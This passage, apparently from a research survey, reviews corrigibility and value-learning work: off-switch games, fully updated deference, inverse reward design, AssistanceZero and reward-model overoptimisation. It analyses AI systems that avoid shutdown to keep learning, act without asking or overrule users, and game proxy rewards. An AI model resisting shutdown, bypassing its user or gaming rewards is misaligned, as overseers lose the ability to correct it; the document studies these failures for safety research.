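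Milli and colleagues have proposed detecting such errors by checking whether the robot's model predicts the human's orders, but Carey describes an error that passes this test. The robot's software treats two different actions as one, and whenever the robot decides on that action, it carries out the worse version. The human always orders the better version, so the robot's predictions look perfect, but if that version is shutting down, the robot never shuts down.

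A wrong sign is a one-character mistake in the code, but it changes the value of an outcome by 104 points. The games therefore show that a robot with a large error in its values may not accept correction, and large errors are the main reason for having an off switch. They do not show that a small error makes a robot incorrigible. Carey thinks large errors are realistic because programmers have to rely on many approximations, since no system can reason about every possible world and set of values.

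Carey proposes a small shutdown module, simple enough for programmers to verify, that overrides everything else. Even if the rest of the system has the wrong prior and reward function, it should have no reason to remove or ignore the module and a slight reason to keep it. The second game in the table shows why this would help, and the third shows why overriding the robot's decision is not enough. Carey considers it feasible to describe such a system as an assistance game but does not do so.

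### When the assistant knows more than its user

In the models so far, the human knows everything that matters about the action. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game*, by Garber, Subramani and colleagues, studies the case where the human and the assistant each know something the other does not. It finds that even a correctly specified assistant, helping a perfectly rational human, sometimes does best by acting without asking.

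In their main example, a user wants to delete some files. Her computer runs version 1.0 or 2.0 of an operating system, and only she knows which. The assistant writes code that suits one of the two versions, and only the assistant knows which one. All four combinations are equally likely:

| | Code for version 1.0 | Code for version 2.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Computer runs 1.0 | +3 | −5 |
| Computer runs 2.0 | −1 | +5 |

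If the assistant always asks, the user cannot tell which version its code is for. Her best strategy is to approve when she has version 2.0 and refuse when she has version 1.0, which earns an average of 1 point. The two do better if the assistant runs code for version 1.0 immediately and asks only about code for version 2.0. She follows the same rule when asked, and the average rises to 1.75 points. The only bad outcome they risk is the mismatch that loses 1 point.

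The assistant bypasses her here for her own benefit, but only because it believes that old code on a new computer does little harm. Suppose such code in fact destroys her backups, which loses 20 points, and she knows this but the assistant doesn't. If the assistant always asked, she would refuse every time and the average would be 0. Running code for version 1.0 without asking lowers the average to −3.

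Giving the user more information can make the assistant ask less often. Garber and colleagues describe a similar game with three versions of the operating system. The best assistant always asks when the user sees only the first digit of the version number, but it runs one kind of code without asking when she sees the whole number, and the average payoff rises from 1 to about 1.33. The extra information gives the pair a new way to avoid the worst outcome, which in this game requires the assistant to act by itself in some cases. Letting the two exchange short messages can also make the assistant ask less often.

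The rule is simple only at the extremes. If the user knows everything relevant that the assistant knows, or the assistant can tell her all of it, at least one optimal strategy is for the assistant to always defer. If the assistant knows everything relevant that the user knows, at least one optimal strategy is for it to never defer. Garber and colleagues don't know how often their surprising examples occur in practice, but a capable assistant will usually know many things its user doesn't, and explaining them all would take too long.

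### The cost of asking, again and again

Garber and colleagues credit Freedman and Gleave with showing that the off-switch game's main result holds only if human feedback takes no time or effort. In practice, someone has to read the proposal, think about it and answer while the assistant waits. An assistant that asked before picking up each mug would be safe but almost useless, and its user might reasonably prefer one that asked only when it was unsure.

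The losses from asking add up when an assistant makes many decisions. In the example with a 10 per cent chance of an unsafe flight, deferring was worth 1.0. If each question reduces that benefit by 0.1, asking about all ten steps of a trip eliminates it.

The assistant could instead ask once about the whole plan, but people judge long plans less reliably than single steps. If a user misjudges each step 2 per cent of the time, and any one misjudgement makes her answer wrong, her answer about a ten-step plan will be wrong about 18 per cent of the time. According to the earlier table, an assistant that gives the flight a 1 per cent chance of being unsafe would accept her verdict on a single booking but overrule her verdict on the whole plan.

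Repetition also gives the assistant a reason to stay switched on. Suppose it has a hundred tasks ahead and its user rejects its first proposal by switching it off. It learns only that this proposal was bad. It could still be useful in the other 99 rounds, so it prefers to do nothing for now and propose something else. The designers can fix this by giving the user a third answer, "wait", which rejects the proposal without ending the game. If she says "stop" instead, a correctly specified assistant can infer that it has nothing useful left to offer.

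An assistant that stays on after its user says "stop", but drops the plan she rejected, has disobeyed her. It may still prevent the worst damage, so this may count as a graceful failure of corrigibility. But the assistant has to believe her when she says the plan is bad, and one that explains every refusal as a mistake would carry the plan out.

Neth adds that some agents don't value information even when it is free. The theorem that free information never makes a decision worse in expectation applies to agents that maximise expected utility and are certain they will update by Bayes' rule. An agent that gives extra weight to bad outcomes may avoid evidence because it could be misleading. Exact Bayesian updating is also computationally intractable in general, so a sophisticated agent should assign some probability to updating incorrectly. Any such probability makes it rational to refuse free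 information in some situations.

Neth doesn't estimate how often those situations arise, and acknowledges that it is unclear whether present AI systems follow decision rules of this type. The misleading-signals argument is harder to dismiss, because people often misstate what they want.

### Fully updated deference

In the off-switch game, the robot can learn about *U* only from the human's decision about the switch, which Hadfield-Menell and colleagues concede is an important limitation. A robot with other sources of information might disable the switch, learn about *U* from them, and then decide for itself whether to act.

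The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which is associated with Yudkowsky, has turned this into a general objection, the problem of fully updated deference. *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022) presents it as MIRI's reply to Russell's research centre in Berkeley. The essay describes a hypothetical AI system that plans to fill the universe with paperclips in people's favourite colour. The system does aim to satisfy their preferences, but the colour is the only thing it is unsure about.

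Suppose a very capable AI system considers three accounts of what people want, all equally likely, and scores outcomes from 0 to 1. It can choose between three courses:

- Acting at once on the best compromise between the accounts would score 0.4 on average.
- Shutting down and leaving people to pursue their own aims would score 0.6, because people know what they want even if they are less capable.
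- Staying on, watching people until it knows which account is correct, and then acting would score 0.95.

The system would rather shut down than act at once, as Russell hoped, but it would rather stay on and learn than do either. Once it has learned all it can, it no longer has a reason to defer. Since it can foresee this, it has a reason to avoid being shut down now.

Designers could try to preserve the system's uncertainty by making it believe that human behaviour reveals nothing about which of the three accounts is correct. But then it would learn nothing from a shutdown order either. If no evidence can resolve its uncertainty, the system decides as if it had a fixed goal, the average of the three accounts.

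Defenders of value learning reply that if one of the three accounts is true, the system's refusal to shut down benefits people, who get an outcome worth 0.95 instead of 0.6. The refusal hurts them only if all three accounts are false, in which case the system's estimate is still 0.95 but the outcome may be worth almost nothing to them. On this view, the problem of fully updated deference reduces to misspecification combined with the difficulty of building systems whose beliefs are as good as their ability to act.

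Critics can accept most of this analysis. They wanted corrigibility because they expect the hypotheses to be wrong, and they hoped it would protect people even then. The argument shows that uncertainty about values cannot provide that protection by itself. Designers still need a learning procedure that would reach the right answer with unlimited data, which is the difficult task they hoped to avoid.

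Several considerations make catastrophe less likely, though they don't make a misspecified system easier to stop. A system may take a long time to learn everything it can, and until then its uncertainty gives people some control. Cognitive scientists might improve their models of human choice as AI systems become more capable, so that each generation of systems has a good enough account of what people want. And a realistic learner would hardly doubt that people want to stay alive, since almost everything they do is evidence of it.

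Designers with a prior good enough to learn human values might do better to use it before building a powerful agent, so that they could inspect the learned values before any system acted on them.

Other defenders doubt that people should want complete obedience, since good parents would not grant an enraged toddler's wish that they were dead. Shah and colleagues value assistance games because one policy both learns what the person wants and acts on it, so the assistant can ask questions when the answers would help. But the comparison with parents assumes that the assistant understands what is good for the person, and a misspecified assistant may be wrong about this yet just as sure as one that is right.

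### What has to survive the error

The assistant that wrongly weighs price against time can still be corrected as long as it thinks some bookings could be bad for its user. When she refuses a booking, it learns that this is one of them. Its mistake about price and time does not affect this reason for accepting correction.

An assistant that lacks any concept of safety could also have a reason to ask and to believe a refusal. Its designers could include a vague hypothesis that a booking is sometimes very bad for reasons the assistant doesn't understand, though this would not help it find a safer flight.

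The assistant may lose this protection as it gains experience. Suppose it starts with no idea how often bookings are bad for unknown reasons, so it treats every rate from 0 to 100 per cent as equally likely. After *n* approvals and no refusals, its estimate of the rate is 1/(*n* + 2). If a bad booking causes a loss of 10 and asking causes a loss of 0.1, it stops asking after 99 approvals. If it next encounters the dangerous airline, it books without giving her a chance to refuse. It would ask again if it treated an unfamiliar airline as a new kind of booking, but an assistant that compares flights only by price and duration may not recognise the airline as unfamiliar.

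Hard-coded obedience survives any error about values, provided the assistant does not try to avoid the order. Carey and Everitt (2023), in *Human Control*, work out what else is needed. They prove that an agent has a non-negative expected value for its user under three conditions:

- It is obedient, so it shuts down whenever she asks.
- It ensures that she is vigilant, meaning that she asks whenever she has reason to expect that continuing would be worse than shutting down.
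- It is cautious, so that shutting it down never leaves her with a negative expected value.

The proof is that whenever continuing would be worse than stopping, she asks the agent to stop and it does. The result is therefore at least as good as if the agent always stopped, and caution guarantees that always stopping has a value of at least zero. The designers can choose what level of value counts as zero. If they choose the baseline value, the three conditions keep the expected outcome at or above baseline, whatever the agent believes about her preferences.

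An obedient travel assistant could still fail to be cautious. If it cancels a user's old flight before she approves the new one, stopping it leaves her without a flight, so she may let it continue. It could also obey every order but make it impossible for her to be vigilant by listing flights without the airline's name.

Carey and Everitt report that no existing algorithm gives a system a reason to accept correction in all plausible toy examples. They propose a new algorithm, but it relies on notions of vigilance and caution that depend on human values. A cautious assistant, for example, must be built to treat being stranded at an airport as bad for its user. Planning her trip well would require much more information about her preferences, so designers may have a better chance of getting caution right.

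## Experiments with simulated and real users of assistive systems

Researchers have tested some of these ideas by deliberately giving an assistant a wrong assumption and measuring what happens. Most researchers simulate the user so that they know exactly what the user wants. A few have run experiments with real people, using a robot arm or an assistant in a video game.

### Extra features and missing features

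The most direct comparison comes from Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2017), in *Should Robots be Obedient?* A simulated person repeatedly orders a robot to take one of ten actions. Each action has ten features, and its value to her is a weighted sum of them. She follows the Boltzmann formula with β at 0.5, so she often orders something other than her best option. The robot estimates her weights from her orders so far and takes the action that looks best under its estimate, whether or not she ordered it. Its score is the extra reward it earns compared with a robot that always obeys:

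$$\Delta = \mathbb{E}[R(\text{robot's action}) - R(\text{ordered action})]$$

A rough calculation from these settings suggests that her orders earn about 70 per cent of the reward that the best actions would. A robot that knows all ten features can eventually earn the rest. Milli and colleagues prove that an ideal Bayesian robot with a correct model never does worse on average than an obedient one. They also find that the robot's eventual advantage is larger when the person makes more mistakes, though the robot takes longer to learn from her noisier orders.

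The next experiment changes the number of features the robot considers. If the robot includes features that the person doesn't care about, it still reaches the highest possible advantage, and along the way it obeys her more often than it would with the right features. If it lacks features that she does care about, it obeys less often than it should and can do worse than a robot that only follows orders.

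Missing features make a robot disobedient because it can't explain some orders. An assistant that knows only the prices of ten flights will rank either the cheapest or the most expensive first, whatever weight it puts on price. If the user orders one of the other eight because it leaves at a convenient time, no weight can explain her order, so the assistant books a different flight. With more features, it can explain almost any order.

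The size of the loss is less alarming, since the same rough calculation suggests that a robot that knows nine of the ten features eventually earns about 95 per cent of the best possible reward. It would have to lack about half of the features before it did no better than an obedient robot. The failure is graceful, but the set-up makes that likely because the simulation draws the features independently, so an action that scores well on the known features is no worse than average on the missing ones. In Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's model, by contrast, all the attributes compete for the same resources, and the robot gains on the included attributes by sacrificing the others.

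The robot also copes well with a wrong estimate of how rational the person is (β) if it has no prior and chooses the weights that make her orders most likely. A wrong β then changes only the scale of the estimated weights, as in Skalse and Abate's analysis. The ideal Bayesian robot, which is best when its model is correct, is more fragile here because β determines how much her orders count against its prior. If it underestimates her rationality, it sticks to its prior for too long.

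### Detecting a missing feature

Orders that make no sense can also warn a robot that its model is missing features. Milli and colleagues prove that their prior-free robot, given a single order, will follow it if any feature weights would make that action the best. With enough features, nearly every order passes this test. They therefore have the robot obey its first ten orders and check whether it would have chosen to follow each one if it had seen only that order. If too many fail, the robot concludes that it is missing features and keeps obeying. In the simulations, this robot earns more reward than the original when features are missing and does just as well when they are not.

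Ten orders are enough because every order depends on every feature. A danger that comes up rarely would be harder to detect. If the dangerous airline appears in one booking out of fifty, there is an 18 per cent chance that it appears in the first ten. The assistant could pass its test and stop automatically obeying orders before the airline first appears.

In *Learning under Misspecified Objective Spaces*, Bobu and Bajcsy (2018) apply a similar idea to physical robots, studying people who push a robot arm to correct it while it works. In one case, a person pushes the arm away because she wants it to keep its distance from her, but none of the goals the robot considers involves her. The robot can often detect that something is wrong, because her push is an inefficient way to achieve any of those goals. Bobu and Bajcsy propose that the robot learn less from such a push. In a study with people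 and a real robot arm, this reduced how much the robot learned that people had not meant to teach it.

*Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections* describes a robot that carries a coffee mug and models only one feature, its distance from the table. When a person pushes the arm down towards the table, the robot's estimate quickly approaches the right value. When she turns the mug upright, an ordinary learner still treats the correction as information about distance, so it infers preferences she does not have and its behaviour swings back and forth.

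The remedy is to estimate β separately for each correction. Suppose turning the mug also lowers the arm slightly, so its reward is 0.3 higher under "stay low" than under "stay high". If the other possible corrections favour neither hypothesis, each turn multiplies the odds for "stay low" by *e*^(0.3β). At a β of 5, five turns produce odds of about 1,800 to 1. If the robot detects the poor fit and lowers β to 0.1, the odds after five turns are about 1.2 to 1.

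The robot still spills the coffee because it cannot represent an upright mug. According to the paper, the method cannot teach the robot the behaviour the person wants. Detection limits the damage from her corrections, but someone then has to add the missing feature.

### When the designer forgets something

Designers can also leave a feature out when they write a reward function by hand. *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) treats the written function as evidence of what its designer wants, not as the goal itself. In the paper's main example, Alice programs a robot to reach a target quickly and to prefer dirt paths to grass. She tests it only on maps with dirt and grass, but the robot later encounters lava, which her reward function leaves out.

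The robot assumes that Alice chose weights that led to good behaviour on her test maps. If *w̃* stands for the weights she wrote, *w\** for the true weights and *M̃* for the test map, the observation model is

$$P(\tilde w \mid w^*, \tilde M) \propto \exp\left(\beta\, \mathbb{E}\big[w^{*\top}\phi(\xi) \mid \xi \sim \pi(\xi \mid \tilde w, \tilde M)\big]\right)$$

Here ξ is a route the robot would take on the test map if it followed Alice's weights, and φ(ξ) counts what it would meet on the way. There is no lava on that map, so the true weight on lava is always multiplied by zero. Any weight on lava would have led to the same behaviour, so the robot stays as uncertain about lava after reading what she wrote as it was in its prior.

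Uncertainty alone does not keep the robot out of the lava. Suppose every step costs one point, and a shortcut across one square of lava saves four steps. The robot considers four possible weights for lava: −10, −3, 2 and 11. Their average is 0, so a robot that maximises expected reward takes the shortcut. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues instead have the robot choose the route with the best worst case:

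$$\xi^* = \arg\max_{\xi}\, \min_{w}\; w^\top \phi(\xi)$$

The worst case for the shortcut is −10, which outweighs the four steps it saves, so the robot goes round.

The experiments test the design on maps with 70 per cent dirt and 30 per cent grass, then give the robot its actual task on new maps with 5 per cent lava. They compare how often it enters lava with how often a robot that takes the written reward literally does. In the simpler versions, the robot has a separate indicator for each type of terrain, including lava, and it avoids lava reliably. It also copes with lava that looks like the target to one sensor and like grass to another. The two sensors always agreed on the test maps, so the robot cannot infer which of them Alice meant to rely on, and it heads for a target that both detect.

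In a harder version, the robot has no indicator for lava. It sees 50 numbers for each square, and their typical values depend on the terrain. The designer fits a reward function to 1,000 examples of dirt, grass and target. The robot still mostly avoids lava, because some of the reward functions that fit the examples would penalise lava's unfamiliar numbers.

This success depends on the hypothesis class. Alice forgot about lava, but the robot could still represent a reward function that penalised it. In another version, a program first labels every square as dirt, grass or target, and the robot evaluates only the labels. All the methods do much worse in this version. If a map had ten squares of lava and each had a 10 per cent chance of being labelled as the target, there would be a 65 per cent chance that at least one was. A robot looking for the target might well head for the mislabelled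 lava.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues say their method cannot be expected to work unless the prior includes a reasonable approximation to the true reward. They also assume that designers make random errors, not systematic ones. The robot is cautious about everything new, so it would avoid a giant pot of gold as well as lava. They suggest the robot should ask the designer about unfamiliar things, but it can ask only about what it recognises as unfamiliar.

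Details of the planning method matter too. Adding the same number to every option's score does not change which has the highest average, but a worst-case rule needs a fixed point of comparison. Of the comparison points the paper tested, the best was what the robot would typically have met on the test maps. The paper suggests this worked because the new maps were so similar and usually had a route much like the ones the robot already knew. The robot would not have that option in a world where every route led through something new.

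### Misread choices

Freedman, Shah and Dragan (2021) study assistants that make wrong assumptions about which options a person had, like the one that didn't account for its user being limited to her employer's booking portal. They sort these errors into types and find that some types make no difference on average, while others can lead the assistant to infer the opposite of the truth.

Both cases are possible in the example of the thrifty and hurried travellers. The thrifty reward function gives the bus a reward of 2 and the train a reward of 1, and the hurried one does the reverse. Suppose the assistant wrongly thinks that the user could also have taken a shared taxi, which both functions would rate 1. This lowers the predicted probability of every other choice by the same proportion under both hypotheses, so the mistake doesn't change the assistant's conclusions.

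Suppose the train is not running, and a hurried user must choose between the bus and an even slower boat. The hurried function gives the boat 0 and the thrifty one gives it 1, because it costs more than the bus. With β at 1, both kinds of traveller would take the bus 73 per cent of the time, so her choice is no evidence of which kind she is. But an assistant that thinks she turned down the train treats her choice as evidence that she is thrifty. After five bus trips, it is more than 99 per cent sure of this, and when the train returns, it books her on the bus.

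As with the five train journeys, a check for poor fit would not help, because the wrong explanation fits every choice.

Chan, Critch and Dragan find something similar with simulated people with systematic biases. If the learner assumes that a person's mistakes are only random, it can do worse than if it had ignored her behaviour and kept its prior. This is compatible with the proportional errors that Hong, Bhatia and Dragan found, because those results concern how much a better model of the person helps. When the learner knows exactly how someone is biased, her behaviour can reveal more than a rational person's would. For example, a rational traveller would put up with an unpleasant connection if the trip was worth it, whether she minded it a little or a lot. A traveller known to give too much weight to the next few minutes may refuse, which reveals how much she dislikes the connection.

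These results suggest a rough ranking of the errors by severity. Extra features mostly slow learning down. Missing features can be serious, but the person's behaviour sometimes reveals them. Misread choices may be the most dangerous in practice, because the learner can become confident even when nothing in the data looks unusual.

### From cooking to building houses

For years, researchers could solve assistance games only in very small worlds. In *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Malik, Palaniappan and colleagues (2018) use the example of a person and a robot who cook together when only the person knows the recipe. At each step she can add bread, meat, tomatoes or nothing. Earlier methods had to consider every rule that assigns one of these four moves to each possible recipe. There are 16 such rules for two recipes and more than a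 million for ten. Malik and colleagues work out her best move directly from the robot's plan, which lets them find exact solutions several orders of magnitude faster. Their method also allows for a person who makes mistakes, but the robot has to know how her choices depend on the value of her options.

AssistanceZero (Laidlaw et al., 2025) works in a much larger world, a version of Minecraft with a grid of 11 by 10 by 10 blocks. A person builds a house, and the assistant helps without seeing the plan. Each correct move earns a point and each incorrect one loses a point. The assistant uses a neural network to predict which block belongs in each place and what the person will do next, then searches ahead using these predictions.

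Such an assistant needs a simulated person to train with, so Laidlaw and colleagues compare eight of them. Two are trained only to earn rewards, one by a method that approximates Boltzmann rationality. Three imitate recordings of five real people, who built 18 houses between them. The other three combine imitation with planning, a method called piKL. This table gives the best version of each type, with the prediction error on people who were building alone:

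| Simulated person | Error in predicting real people | House complete after 10 minutes |
|---|---|---|
| Approximately Boltzmann-rational | 12.23 | 99% |
| Trained to plan for reward (AlphaZero) | 6.85 | 100% |
| Imitation | 1.89 | 41% |
| Imitation with planning (piKL) | 1.98 | 75% |
| Real people | – | 80% |

The error is a cross-entropy, so lower is better. If it is in nats, the usual unit, the imitation model typically gave people's actual moves a probability of about 15 per cent, and the approximately Boltzmann-rational model gave them about one in 200,000. The standard observation model of value learning therefore predicted real builders very badly, even though their goal was simple and the model was given it.

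Laidlaw and colleagues also trained an assistant with each of eight simulated people and tested every assistant with all eight. Of their experiments, this is the closest to a test of an assistant with a wrong model of its user. Most of the assistants still helped: the simulated person finished at least as much of the house with fewer moves. The assistants trained with the two reward-driven builders did worst, and those trained with the piKL builders did best. A wrong model of the person thus usually made the assistant less useful but not harmful, though the paper's overall results include some failures.

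AssistanceZero, trained with the best piKL model, then worked with 16 real people. Each built the same house five times, once for practice and then in four conditions whose order varied: alone, with AssistanceZero, with an assistant trained to imitate a human helper, and with an expert human. Participants rated AssistanceZero's helpfulness 3.1 out of 5, compared with 1.7 for the imitator and 4.0 for the expert. They also needed significantly fewer moves with AssistanceZero than alone. In simulation, where the numbers are more precise, AssistanceZero reduced the person's moves from 245 to 179 and built about a quarter of the house.

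This study is especially useful because people also built alone, which measures baseline value. Real users did better with AssistanceZero than alone, even though its model of their behavior was imperfect. Milli and colleagues compare their robot with an obedient one, and the lava experiments use a literal robot for comparison, so neither directly shows whether people would have been better off without a robot.

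An assistant in this world can also do worse than no assistant at all. Laidlaw and colleagues tried 21 versions of a more standard training method. In the worst case, the simulated person and the assistant completed 62 per cent of the house, compared with 71 per cent for the person alone. The cause was poor training rather than a false belief about the person's values, but the result gives some idea of how much harm an unhelpful assistant can do here. Some versions rewarded the assistant only for its own correct blocks. Laidlaw and colleagues warn that this could be dangerous, because the assistant might stop the person from placing blocks in order to place them itself.

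The tests used houses that were new to the assistant but came from the same collection as its training houses. The experiment therefore shows that the assistant can handle an unfamiliar house, but not whether it can help a user who wants to build a bridge or wants the garden left alone.

### The assistance games of 2026

Newer methods offer stronger guarantees but have been tested less against wrong assumptions. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac propose a robot that treats a person's moves as deliberate signals. In their game with two shapes, the robot takes a side block as proof that the person wants the first shape, for which only a side block works. Their simulations vary the robot's starting belief and the person's assumed rationality. They exclude clearly bad moves, and they include no real users and no simulated person who fails to signal.

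Suppose 30 per cent of such people want the first shape. The rest want the second, and because a side block and a top block suit it equally well, they choose between the two at random. The ordinary robot, which assumes that people build as if alone, would fail the 30 per cent who want the first shape. The robot that expects signals would help all of them but misread half of the others, so it would fail 35 per cent of users.

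If only 1 per cent of people want the first shape, the ordinary robot fails 1 per cent of users and the robot that expects signals fails 49.5 per cent. If everyone signals, the robot that expects signals never fails. The difference comes entirely from how people choose between two moves that seem equally good to them. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac's claim that such a robot gives people more control therefore holds only if people know how it interprets their moves. The paper acknowledges that earlier research raised a similar concern.

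Ananthakrishnan and colleagues avoid part of the problem by letting the assistant see the reward from each round, so it can learn which responses work without a list of possible values. They prove that over many rounds the person and the assistant can earn close to 63 per cent of what the best fixed pair of strategies would have earned, and that no efficient method can guarantee a larger share unless a widely held conjecture in computer science is false. The proof requires the person, like the assistant, to follow a particular learning algorithm, so the guarantee does not cover people who behave differently. It also assumes that the assistant's actions do not change the person's preferences, which excludes users who come to like whatever it recommends.

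### How demanding the tests were

In most of these experiments, the assistant had little opportunity to find its own worst errors. Milli and colleagues' robot chooses among ten actions. If the errors in its estimates followed a bell curve, the largest of ten would be about 1.5 standard deviations above average, while the largest of a million would be about 4.9. With heavy-tailed errors, the difference would be far greater. AssistanceZero has more than 20,000 possible actions, but the rules allow only a small share of them at any moment. Removing its search during the tests did not change its results, so its success is weak evidence of what a much stronger search would do with a wrong model. None of these experiments increased optimisation strength step by step while holding the error fixed, as researchers have done with ensembles of reward models for language models.

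Most of the mistakes also did little lasting harm. A user can break a misplaced block, and the simulated person in *Should Robots be Obedient?* faces a fresh set of actions at every step, whatever the robot did before. This favours learners that improve with experience, because they survive their early errors. Lava is the main exception, and the robot needed both uncertainty and a worst-case rule to stay safe there.

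Small studies with real people can also miss rare failures. If an assistant did something terrible in one session out of a hundred, a study of 16 participants with one session each would have an 85 per cent chance of missing it.

Finally, the experimenters introduced the errors themselves, by removing a feature at random, leaving lava off a map or having someone turn a mug upright. This let them measure the harm precisely, but designers' real omissions may follow a pattern. People tend to overlook what they have never seen go wrong, so designers may omit a feature that hardly affects ordinary choices but matters a great deal in unusual ones. A more realistic experiment would let participants care about something the assistant's designers had not been told about, make some of the damage permanent, and repeat the test with increasingly strong search.

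## Evidence from language models: uncertain reward models and deployed systems

With language models, researchers can hold a flawed reward function fixed, vary how much they optimise it, and measure how the true reward changes. The experiments with robots and building games did not include this test.

### How several reward models stand in for a posterior

Developers usually start by having annotators read two responses to each prompt and pick the better one. They then train a reward model, typically a language model altered to output a single number, to score the chosen responses higher. The training method assumes that annotators follow the Boltzmann formula with β at 1, so the chance that they pick a response depends on the gap between the two scores. Training adjusts the network to make the annotators' actual choices as probable as possible.

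The reward model can then improve a language model in two ways. In best-of-*n* sampling, the language model generates *n* responses and the system returns the one with the highest score. In reinforcement learning, training changes the language model so that it generates higher-scoring responses, usually with a penalty for diverging from the original model.

An ordinary reward model gives each response one score and no indication of how reliable the score is, so it lacks the uncertainty that defines a value learner. Developers commonly substitute an ensemble, training several reward models on the same comparisons from different random starting points. The models fit the data about equally well. They should agree where the data clearly show which response is better, but their scores may differ elsewhere, and the spread serves as a measure of uncertainty.

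*A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF* (Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2026) treats the members of an ensemble as samples from a posterior. Five samples give only a rough estimate of a posterior. Even if they really came from a normal posterior, the estimated variance would typically be off by about 71 per cent.

Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, compare three ways to combine the scores. The system can take their average, take the lowest, or subtract a multiple of their variance from the average. Suppose five reward models score three responses, and the penalty is half the variance:

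| Response | Five scores | True reward | Average | Lowest | Average minus penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bad, but fools four models | 2, 2, 2, 2, −3 | −3 | 1 | −3 | −1 |
| Decent | 0.5 from each | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Bad, and fools all five | 2 from each | −3 | 2 | 2 | 2 |

If only the first two responses are available, the average picks the bad one and both cautious rules pick the decent one. If the third is available too, all the rules pick it.

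Hahami and colleagues show that the three rules are limits or approximations of a single formula. For *K* models with scores *r*ᵢ, it is

$$\tilde r = -\tau \ln\left(\frac{1}{K}\sum_{i=1}^{K} e^{-r_i/\tau}\right)$$

The formula gives the average score when τ is large and the lowest score when τ is very small. With τ at 1, the first response scores about −1.4. The third scores 2 for every value of τ because every model gives it a 2. Hahami and colleagues say the formula is only as informative as the posterior it uses.

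### The true score rises, then falls

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, replaced the human annotators with a "gold" reward model of 6 billion parameters, whose scores counted as the true reward. They trained smaller proxy models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on its choices. As they optimised a language model harder against one of these proxies, the gold score rose and then fell.

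If *d* is the square root of the Kullback–Leibler divergence from the starting model, these formulas fit the gold score well:

$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d) = d\,(a - b\,d), \qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d\,(a - b \ln d)$$

The constants *a* and *b* depend on the method and the proxy. Larger proxies and more comparisons led to higher gold scores. Gao and colleagues chose the first formula using data for up to 1,000 responses per prompt, and it then correctly predicted the results for up to 60,000.

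Under the first formula, the gain disappears when *d* is twice its value at the peak, which means four times the divergence. If best-of-*n* peaked at 5 nats, with about 400 responses per prompt, it would lose the whole gain only at 20 nats, with more than a billion responses per prompt. Reinforcement learning would lose its gain sooner, because its divergence grew roughly with the square of the number of training steps. Under the second formula, that would take about 2.7 times as many steps as reaching the peak. It is uncertain whether the formulas hold that far. Zero is the score of the language model before optimisation, which may already be useful, so a negative score would not mean that people were worse off than with no model.

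Gao and colleagues point out that the gold score would never fall if it and the reward model's errors were independent and normally distributed. The score did fall, so either the errors have a different distribution, such as one with a heavy tail, or they depend on the gold score. Kwa and colleagues found mostly light tails in two other reward models, so dependence is the more likely explanation if the models are comparable.

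More data allows more optimisation, but not much more. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, prove an upper limit on the true gain Δ that any method can achieve with *M* comparisons and a divergence of at most *K* nats:

$$\Delta \le \sigma \sqrt{2 \min\{K,\; \ln(1 + 2pM)\}}$$

Here σ is the standard deviation of the true reward across responses, and *p* is the share of all possible responses that are relevant to a given prompt. If *p* is 1, going from 600 comparisons to 300,000 raises the limit that the data places on the gain from about 3.8σ to 5.2σ. The divergence worth allowing grows with the logarithm of the number of comparisons, so doubling them justifies about 0.7 nats more, which in best-of-*n* sampling means choosing from twice as many responses.

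The proof assumes that the rewards of different responses are independent, so it leaves out most of what a reward model learns by generalising. The predicted growth with data still matched experiments that used a 70-billion-parameter gold model and proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters. For the smallest proxy, a logarithm fitted about as well as the square root of a logarithm.

In both studies, the annotator's preferences are the true ones by definition. The proxy's errors come from too little data or too small a network, and sometimes from random mistakes in the labels. A human annotator may also make systematic mistakes, for example by preferring confident answers to correct ones. A gold model that stands in for her cannot reveal these mistakes, because her preferences then count as the true ones.

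### Abrupt drops with capability

The formulas describe a gradual decline that developers could predict and stop in time, but true reward can also fall suddenly. In *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022) trained agents of varying capability on flawed rewards in four simulated settings, including road traffic and a video game. More capable agents often earned a higher proxy reward and a lower true reward than less capable ones. In some cases, true reward dropped sharply once capability passed a threshold.

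One example is the trick described earlier of stopping cars on a motorway ramp. This increases the proxy reward, which is based on average speed, because a merging car slows down the many cars already on the motorway. Agents with small networks let the car merge and only those with larger networks stopped it, so tests of the small agents would not have revealed the problem.

Gao and colleagues, by contrast, compared language models with 1.2 and 6 billion parameters and found that the gap between proxy and gold scores was almost the same for both, and that their gold scores peaked at almost the same divergence. The larger model gained less from optimisation because it was better to begin with. The two studies may differ because a somewhat larger language model writes better versions of the same kinds of answer, while the larger traffic agent found a new kind of action. If so, smooth changes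 in the past are weak evidence about a system that is about to gain new options, such as the ability to edit the tests that score it.

### What ensembles improve

Coste and colleagues tested ensembles in a set-up like Gao and colleagues', with a 7-billion-parameter gold model. In one version, they flipped a quarter of the labels, because human annotators often disagree at about that rate. The five members of each ensemble used the same data and differed only in their random seeds.

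With best-of-*n* sampling from up to 12,500 responses, ensembles raised the final gold score by up to about 30 per cent over a single reward model, and by up to about 75 per cent with the flipped labels. Taking the ensemble's lowest score or penalising variance prevented any decline, but averaging the scores did so only when the labels were clean.

In reinforcement learning, the cautious rules reduced the decline, and adding a small divergence penalty eliminated it. A single reward model needed a penalty 20 times as large, which noticeably reduced performance. This is good evidence that value learning under uncertainty fails gracefully when the errors are random, because each ensemble member fits the random mistakes differently and the other members' scores can offset or override its errors.

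In *Helping or Herding?*, Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) reached a less favourable conclusion. They trained five language models from scratch at each of three sizes, then turned each into five reward models for each of three tasks, two of which used human preference data. At each size, the 25 reward models for a task were almost equally accurate on ordinary test data. But on both tasks with preference data, when two reward models built from different language models each chose the best of 16 responses, their choices differed more than half the time.

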